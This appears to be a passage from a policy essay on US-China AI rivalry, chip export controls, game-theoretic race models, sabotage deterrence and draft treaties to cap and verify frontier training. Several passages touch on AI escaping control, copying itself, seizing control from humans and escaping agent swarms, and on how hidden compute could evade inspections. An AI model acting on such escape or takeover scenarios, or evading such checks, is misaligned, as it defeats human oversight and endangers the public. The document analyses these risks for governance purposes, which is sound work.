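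Events since he wrote in 2025 count partly against his argument. The hotline and the talks on testing models began with the controls still in place. But neither government has agreed to limit its own AI, so the controls may still hinder a more ambitious agreement.

### Chips now or dependence later

The defenders' most general reply is that a chip sold today adds to China's compute as soon as it starts running, while any dependence it creates is uncertain and comes later.

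Suppose the United States refuses to sell China 100 units of compute a year, and Chinese plants respond by making 20 extra units in the first year, 40 in the second, and so on. In the fifth year the extra production equals the missing imports, but by then China is 200 units short in total. It makes up that loss at the end of the ninth year, or the nineteenth if the extra production grows half as fast. These numbers are invented and ignore chips wearing out, but they illustrate why people's views of the controls depend on when they expect the most important advances in AI. Someone who expects them by 2030 has a strong reason to refuse the sale. There is more reason to worry about Huawei's growth if the contest is expected to last decades.

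The Cairo Review essay disagrees about the timing. It notes that some supporters of the controls now expect a clear American advantage to take a decade, and it argues that human-level AI will probably come sooner. Human-level AI could arrive before that advantage if China already has enough chips for the next few generations of models, as the essay claimed in 2025.

The calculation also assumes that selling chips would prevent the extra Chinese production. But Beijing can let companies import H200s for their hardest work and require them to buy Chinese chips for everything else. China would then get the 100 units a year and still build up its own industry.

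## The case that limits must be joint

Most of the people quoted so far assume that a country gains by being first to build superhuman AI. Others disagree, arguing that if nobody can control such an AI, the country that builds it first suffers along with everyone else. A limit on American labs alone may then only change which country loses control. On this view, a limit protects Americans only if it also binds China.

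### How rivalry makes developers careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which taking more precautions slows a team down. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

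Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table uses this formula, and the longer ones for better-informed teams, with μ set to 1.

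| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases so do extra teams. Less obviously, information also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions, so it has more reason to gamble than a team that doesn't know how capable it is. At low enmity, the risk can fall again once everyone's capability is public, because a team that knows it is far ahead has no need to hurry.

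When developers know each other's capabilities, a leader whose capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe at full enmity (e = 1) and a 60% chance at half (e = 0.5). This result is consistent with Amodei's view that a longer lead leaves more room for safety, but a less hostile rival has the same effect.

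The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they have no promises to check through inspections. They would only learn more about each other, which is harmful in the model. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions, and warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust they would need.

### Why winning might not help the winner

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They reason from the assumptions of those who want to race: that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

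A race would raise the risk of war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that power's ability to retaliate, so China would have reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished its project. China might expect that a limited strike wouldn't lead to nuclear war. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work for something so large. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety work.

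If the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built. A decisive advantage requires AI that improves too fast for rivals to catch up, but the faster it improves, the less time there is to develop methods of control. If the United States did keep control, the company or officials in charge would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy, which the race was supposed to defend, would survive that.

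They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. (Their printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.)

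A country may still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, building is the smaller risk. But they argue that this comparison leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If those add more than ten percentage points to the risk of building, the government should hold back. It should also hold back if an agreement cuts the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

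*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It finds that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, competitors race however bad the shared catastrophe would be. For example, if a rival will build the same dangerous AI anyway, a competitor that holds back gives up the advantage without reducing the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also assumes that each country is tempted to cheat. In his example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances alone and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But he assumes only a 20% chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If the chance is above 34% and his other figures stay the same, a country gets less from advancing alone than from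 a joint pause, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

The choice between the two models therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith wants both American sceptics and China to be "properly scared".

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which would restrain the AI race through the threat of sabotage, without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The name comes from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Expecting this, neither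 the United States nor China would try. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to strike back after an attack it would almost certainly notice. Under MAIM it has to strike first, based on what it believes about a project it can't fully see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers this the main weakness. Spies can watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leave few traces. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed comparatively little compute. A country that missed such an advance might act too late, and one that mistook a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project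 might start a needless war. Spying on a lab closely enough to judge its progress could also mean stealing its secrets.

Another objection is that nobody has defined what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with the clear red line in nuclear deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that sabotage works only if there is a stage of progress that rivals can both detect and stop in time. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the labs' security would also have to be good enough to keep models from terrorists but poor enough to let a rival government watch and sabotage the work.

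Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even allies would be alarmed by a country that let AI design its successors with little human oversight. That makes a response more likely, but it doesn't help officials see what a rival's lab is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence may also be temporary, since technical progress can make a project harder to find or disrupt.

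Two proposals from RAND researchers do not rely on threats of preventive attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI infrastructure so resilient that an attacker would gain little. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

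### Pause first, then negotiate

Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause anyway, which Lifland says is partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious. The government would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. American labs would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

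The group's preferred deal, Plan A, would begin in 2029. As Gan describes it, the two countries would let AI reach the level of top human experts, pause there from 2035 to 2040, and train models only in data centres open to inspection.

Gan also compares one-sided and joint pauses in a simulation. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the United States alone cuts it to 29%, and China's participation lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. After about 12 months, however, a country that starts six months behind catches up with one that has stopped, so only a joint pause can continue safely. A 24-month joint pause cuts the risk to 7%.

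These figures describe a scenario, and Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project, including the basic level of danger in the 80% scenario and the 12 months China needs to catch up. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish development removes the danger from the other's AI. If both countries have to finish before the danger ends, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%, hardly lower than in the race.

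An American pause would leave little time for negotiation. The START nuclear talks took nine years, but the United States would have only about a year by Gan's figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates perhaps six months. If talks failed near the end of that period, American labs would resume with almost no lead, and their ability to go slowly without losing would depend on their advantage in compute.

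The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends smaller steps, such as agreeing on what counts as a "genuine security threat" and publishing research on how to control AI. Publishing research hardly requires inspectors. If only American labs published their safety methods, the United States might still gain, because Chinese models could become safer.

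### What a draft agreement would ban

Governments could not simply copy an existing treaty, but drafts of a treaty limiting AI go back several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written a much more detailed draft, which Lifland names as an alternative to Plan A.

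The proposal would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token, that is enough to train a model with 50 billion weights on about 3.3 trillion tokens of text. The limit is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using existing AI models.

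Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some unapproved training but could not finish a banned run in any useful time.

Limits on compute alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues report that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance general AI or help people evade inspections, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving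 cars.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that could admit other countries. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project by other means. The halt would start with modest transparency measures and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that no government has the political will for it yet.

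They also warn that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, since inspectors would otherwise have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. This warning is more urgent now than when they published it in November 2025, because AI models have begun to help develop their successors.

### Who gains under a joint ceiling

A joint limit can take two forms that affect China differently. If both countries stop all frontier development on the same day, the American lead stays as it is. If they agree on a maximum level of capability, American labs reach it first and wait while Chinese labs catch up. After that, both countries' models are equally good, and the country that can run more copies has the advantage.

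Assume the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and that each unit can run ten million copies of the best permitted model. Once both countries reach the ceiling, the United States can run 90 million copies and China 10 million. This might look quite safe to officials in Washington, because China can't surprise the United States with a better model, and there are nine American AI workers, programmers or cyberattackers for every Chinese one.

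Chinese leaders could see the same rule as a way to make an American advantage permanent. A country with fewer chips can compensate by building better models or finding better algorithms, but the ceiling would rule out better models and perhaps much of the search for better algorithms. China also has about four times as many people, so the United States would have about 37 times as much AI per person. If the chip controls stayed in place, China would have given up its best way to compensate for a chip shortage that the United States had caused.

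The United States would take a risk too, because its advantage would then depend almost entirely on chips. If American compute doubled every year and Chinese compute tripled, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 9 to 6 after one year and to 4 after two. China would catch up in about five and a half years, and American labs could not respond by building a better model.

Washington would therefore want to keep the chip controls while a ceiling is in force, and Beijing would have good reason to demand their removal. The MIRI draft is closer to Beijing's position, since it aims export controls mainly at countries that don't join. Another possibility is to let China buy more chips for monitored sites where they run only permitted models. That would make the ceiling fairer, but it would also give China more chips to train with if it left the agreement.

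### What inspectors can and cannot check

The main objection to any joint limit is that each country would suspect the other of cheating. Some cheating would be easy to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors can confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre by visiting it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that they could check chip identifiers and activity logs, and use tamper-evident seals like those on nuclear materials. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could also count new chips as they leave the factory.

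*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the START treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent. Under it, American and Russian inspectors counted missiles and warheads. Unlike a missile, a chip has more than one use, and the same chip can train a forbidden model and later run a permitted one. To tell these uses apart, inspectors could repeat part of a declared computation and compare the results, or look for patterns of activity typical of training. Such agreements can also break down early, as when Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, before it expired, alleging American violations.

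Hidden sites are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They reject voluntary declarations because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. Electricity use is a good guide only to the largest sites. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 15 megawatts with their cooling, about as much as a mid-sized factory. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they could exceed the threshold for the draft's training ban in three days. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several small sites, which makes each site less conspicuous.

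Algorithms are the hardest to check, because a researcher can improve one without leaving a physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might police the research limits in the MIRI draft, but leaves open which research to forbid. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to cover. Interviews will be less useful if AI models take over the work, since a secret project would then need very few people. Inspecting training code also carries a security risk, because an inspector who sees a new method can copy it.

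### How long an agreement could hold

Gan's November 2026 paper examines whether a country that detects cheating would still have time to respond. Both countries keep adding chips during a joint pause in AI development, so a secret project can advance faster the later it starts. In his main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models doesn't change.

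As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring. In the example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement. If each country needs two months to restart its own programme, the period falls to 10.9 months. A verified commitment to do equal amounts of safety research extends the period to 25.5 months, because cooperation then becomes more valuable.

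Gan acknowledges that the month figures rest on invented payoffs and costs, so we can learn little from them about a real treaty. The mechanism is more credible, and it counts against Plan A's five-year pause unless monitoring gets much cheaper or the countries also limit new chips. Gan's agreement is also risky because, at the start of the pause, it requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but about two out of three attempts would still succeed.

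The chip controls both help and hinder such an agreement. If China had as much compute as the United States but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at Gan's original monitoring cost. That supports Amodei's view that talks are easier from a position of strength. But if the United States expected to win 60% rather than 50% of the power at stake in an open race, China would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last only 2.9 months.

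## Whether capability limits appeal to Chinese policymakers

A joint limit is possible only if Beijing wants one, and Bessent has told Americans that it doesn't. Chinese officials haven't quite said so themselves. The slowdown plan they responded to in September 2026 came from an American executive who was also asking for tighter chip controls, so their replies don't show how they would respond to a limit without those controls. China has reasons both to accept a limit and to reject one, and it has given up little in the steps it has taken so far.

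### What officials and experts said in September

On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's essay. He complained of fearmongering and called on all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Qi. He did not say in these remarks whether AI should advance more slowly.

The Commerce Ministry was harsher, but reports differ on what it was responding to. Stan presents its charge that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" as a response to Amodei's essay. According to ABC News, the ministry was responding to the FBI and two other American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models a few days before the essay. The ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States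 of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". At least some of its anger was therefore about distillation, and it would be a mistake to read its words as a considered response to the idea of slowing down.

A Global Times editorial of 13 September said that Amodei might appear to be writing about global AI security, but called his essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

The experts in state media mostly questioned American motives. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that China's open-source models are commercial rivals to Anthropic's own. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming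 edge.

State media choose whom to quote, and several of these people specialise in trade or telecoms. Their comments show which message Beijing wanted to promote, but they are much weaker evidence of what officials say to each other about losing control of AI.

### How much of the objection concerns chips

Xiang Ligang and the Global Times editorial both object to a plan that asks China to cooperate while holding it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same difficulty in an interview with ABC News, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute.

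This objection would be much weaker if the United States dropped the chip controls, but Ma's and Li's would not. Ma thinks the call to slow down is itself a way to stop competitors from catching up, and he would presumably say so even if Nvidia could sell China any chip. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy, is easier to satisfy, because he blames American zero-sum thinking and wants the major economies to coordinate.

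Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a list of Chinese conditions. The Center for American Progress discusses two of them. One is that the two countries separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The other is that the United States prove that any rules bind its own companies, for example by investigating Anthropic and submitting it to outside audits.

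The second condition may be fairly easy to meet. The centre notes that state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and that Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. In 2026 the federal government also took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, while Chinese open-weight models stayed available to Americans.

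The first condition is harder, because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that finds security holes can protect a country's banks or attack another country's, and a model that does AI research well is commercially valuable but also the main reason people worry about losing control. If Beijing counted only obvious weapons as genuine threats, the two governments could agree on a definition that did not cover recursive self-improvement.

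The condition still allows some limits. The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The proposal is the closest thing to a capability limit in that month's Chinese statements, though it covers particular dangerous capabilities rather than general progress.

### Why a limit might suit Beijing

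China's main AI policies focus on using the technology. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government rather than human-level general AI. They regard robots as a particular strength because China already makes so many of the parts. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 set a target of over 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. A limit on AI capabilities would hardly interfere with these plans if people could keep using existing models. For example, a Chinese car factory that has yet to install today's models would lose little if nobody were allowed to build better ones for five years.

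Chan was describing the government, and he noted that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching general AI. He testified in April, before the summer's incidents and warnings. If Chinese officials have since concluded that self-improving AI could decide the balance of power, they may now care much more about frontier AI.

China is also behind, and a ceiling would let its labs catch up in model quality without having to outspend American ones.

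The third reason is political. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, and that an AI causing chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party censors chatbots for political content, so it has reason to dislike software that nobody can control.

But the centre also thinks the party probably fears American labs more than Chinese ones, which the party believes it controls. If so, Beijing would most like American labs to slow down while Chinese labs carry on. Fear of runaway AI would lead it to accept limits on Chinese labs only if Washington demanded them in return for limits on American labs, or if Chinese labs also began to have frightening accidents.

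### Why Beijing might refuse

A government that expects to win the AI race has less reason to agree to stop. Qi's article cites the Stanford AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and describes American calls for a slowdown as a sign of anxiety. According to Chan, China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the export controls, with a focus on chips. Officials who have invested heavily in catching up may not want to accept capability limits just before the investment pays off.

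Verification is another obstacle, because inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres, some of which presumably serve the army and the security services. China was never a party to START, the usual model for such inspections. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and the same dispute could undo an AI agreement.

A ceiling could also make the American advantage in chips permanent, especially if the chip controls stayed in place.

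A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a Chinese official values overtaking the United States at 1, a ceiling that both countries respect at 0.5, staying behind at 0.3, complying while the United States cheats at 0.1, and a disaster at 0.

Let r be the chance that a race ends in disaster, p the chance that China wins the race if there is no disaster, and q the chance that the United States cheats on a ceiling. Racing is then worth (1 − r)(0.3 + 0.7p), and the ceiling is worth 0.5 − 0.4q. The table gives the value of p below which the official prefers the ceiling.

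| Chance that a race ends in disaster | Chance that the United States cheats | Official prefers the ceiling if China's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 37% |
| 10% | 25% | 21% |
| 30% | 0% | 59% |
| 30% | 25% | 39% |

The numbers are invented, and the model favors a ceiling by assuming that no disaster can happen under one, but it shows how much distrust matters. An official who comes to think a race is three times as dangerous becomes much more willing to accept a ceiling, but a one-in-four chance that the United States will cheat cancels nearly all of that increase.

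Chip controls make China less likely to win a race, which makes a ceiling more attractive, but they also make the ceiling worth less, because China would run fewer copies of the permitted model. Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster and no cheating, and that without controls China has a 40% chance of winning and the ceiling is worth 0.55. Racing is then worth 0.52, so the official prefers the ceiling. Now suppose the controls lower the value of the ceiling to 0.45. If they also cut China's chance of winning to 20%, racing is worth 0.40 and the official still prefers the ceiling. If they cut it only to 30%, racing is worth 0.46 and the official would rather race.

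On this reasoning, leaky controls are the worst kind for reaching an agreement, because they give Beijing a grievance without giving it much reason to settle. Amodei's wish for both talks and strict controls makes sense if the controls work, but Xiang's complaint that the two contradict each other is more persuasive if they don't.

### What Beijing has proposed to other countries

Xi Jinping has publicly warned about losing control of AI more often than Trump has. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing set up in 2026, he said countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He repeated the point in Washington in September, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), and again in Shenzhen in November.

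Xi's proposals for global governance, however, mostly aim to spread AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing and risk levels, but it also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which is how Beijing describes export controls. In his speech at the launch, Xi put openness first, and listeners took him to mean the free release of Chinese models. That policy is hard to combine with a limit on capabilities, since a government can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts thought Xi was hinting that Beijing might restrict open models if they caused security problems.

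The head of the Ministry of State Security also published an article calling for a faster start on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", ABC News reports. This suggests that concern about AI extends beyond scientists. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the ministry's job is to catch spies and protect the party's rule. The minister could be referring to leaked data and foreign propaganda as easily as to an AI that escapes its developers' control.

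### What Chinese rules require

China regulates the release of AI models more tightly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing these models, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions on banned subjects, many of them political.

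China already requires companies to get permission before they offer AI models to the public, and officials could add tests for hacking or for help with biological weapons. The current tests cover the content of a model's answers but hardly measure its capabilities. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese lab could use an unregistered model internally to build the next one, which is the use that worries Amodei most.

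The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, comes closer to that worry. The first version lists, among future risks, an AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to seize control from humans. The framework is not binding, and neither are the commitments to test models and set up safety teams that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Neither document limits how capable a model may become or how fast a lab may improve it. Chan adds that CAISI, the American testing body, and others have found Chinese models weaker than American ones in basic protections, such as resistance to users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, but anyone can download the open models and repeat such tests.

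Research on elite opinion in China suggests that concern about catastrophic risks from AI is real but not dominant. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, traces how this concern moved within a few years from the fringes into leading technical and policy circles. In March 2024, several eminent Chinese scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval, which comes close to a limit on recursive self-improvement.

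Yao and the others chose to attend a meeting on AI safety, so their views are weak evidence of what the average official thinks. People in China who worry about "loss of control" may also mean different things by it. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many Chinese definitions of the term. An official who takes it to mean that the state has lost control of a company could support strict rules and still see no need to slow frontier AI development.

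### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When the Chinese lab Moonshot released its frontier model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

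Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible gain of 57.5, or about a sixth. The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, probably because much of that skill comes from being good at programming in general. A lab can remove training material on breaking into networks, but a model still needs to understand how software fails to program well. The case shows that Moonshot was willing to try this method, but also that the method can do little.

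Moonshot's motives may have been mixed. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, had prompted the White House to accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, and the administration reportedly considered action against Chinese open-weight models. A company that wants American customers has a commercial reason to look careful. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough chips and the missing material can retrain it to recover some of the lost skill.

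The episode is still a little evidence against the view that Chinese labs will ignore safety altogether, because Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test its competitors would see. But this was one company's choice about one skill in one model, and we can't infer from it whether the Chinese government would order every lab to stop at a given level.

### The September summit and the incident hotline

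*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to new talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as describing the session as part of the regular trade consultations, so trade negotiators were in charge on both sides.

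Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced two results on AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, which is the hotline Amodei welcomed. Neither result limits what anyone may build. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs, but that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

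A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and started attacking Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an act of war, and a prompt call from Washington could help. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, recounts a CNN report of a near miss in the spring. An American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and special forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the hotline to the incident.

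EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The two countries' older hotlines have a poor record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry refused a call from the American defense secretary.

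Chinese state media have asked for more detail than Washington has offered in public. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, listed what the November round might settle, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). It called for agreement on how to grade risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents a country must report, how fast and with what information, and what follows if it doesn't. A country that accepted such rules would have to reveal some of its labs' failures. The account's third point was wider international participation. None of the three mentions a slower pace of AI development.

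### What happened in November and December

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of some minimal guardrails. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

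Bessent described one firmer result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so this would extend the same principle to conventional war. The agreement restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable labs can make it. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs still needed to keep their lead.

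It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and neither government appears to have announced one by 5 December. The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

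The autumn's diplomacy shows that Beijing is willing to talk about AI risks while chip controls get tighter. China held the first AI dialogue less than two weeks after the American accusation of distillation, and Xi asked for cooperation on safety on the day a new chip restriction took effect. Wang adds that the US trade representative had kept chip controls off the agenda in September. Accepting a limit on its own labs would be a much bigger concession. In Shenzhen it was Trump who rejected international rules, and the American government has not publicly proposed a joint limit, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept one, and Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" remains untested.

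### What would show real interest

Speeches and voluntary frameworks are weak evidence that capability limits appeal to Chinese policymakers, because they require very little of a government. An action would be better evidence if it delayed a Chinese lab or revealed something Beijing would rather hide.

The hotline offers an early test of China's willingness to cooperate. China could name the office that answers it and agree on a written list of incidents to report. Reporting an accident at a Chinese lab before foreigners found out about it would then be stronger evidence.

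A stronger sign would be a domestic rule covering models that companies use only in-house. Beijing could require human approval before an AI model trains its successor, or impose a waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days. Beijing wouldn't need American consent, and a binding rule would slow Chinese labs whether or not anyone abroad believed in it. An order to keep the weights of a powerful open model private would also be a meaningful sign, because China would be giving up part of its strategy of getting the world to build on its models.

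On verification, China could propose that each side let the other's inspectors count the chips in one civilian data centre. These visits would reveal little about either country's total compute, but they would show whether Beijing objects to inspection in principle or only to what inspectors might find.

Beijing could also say what it would want in return for a ceiling, such as a certain number of H200s or amount of chipmaking equipment. The offer could be a trick to get the chips, so Washington would have to release them in stages, after each inspection. But American officials could learn from it whether China rejects all limits or only limits that come with the present chip controls.

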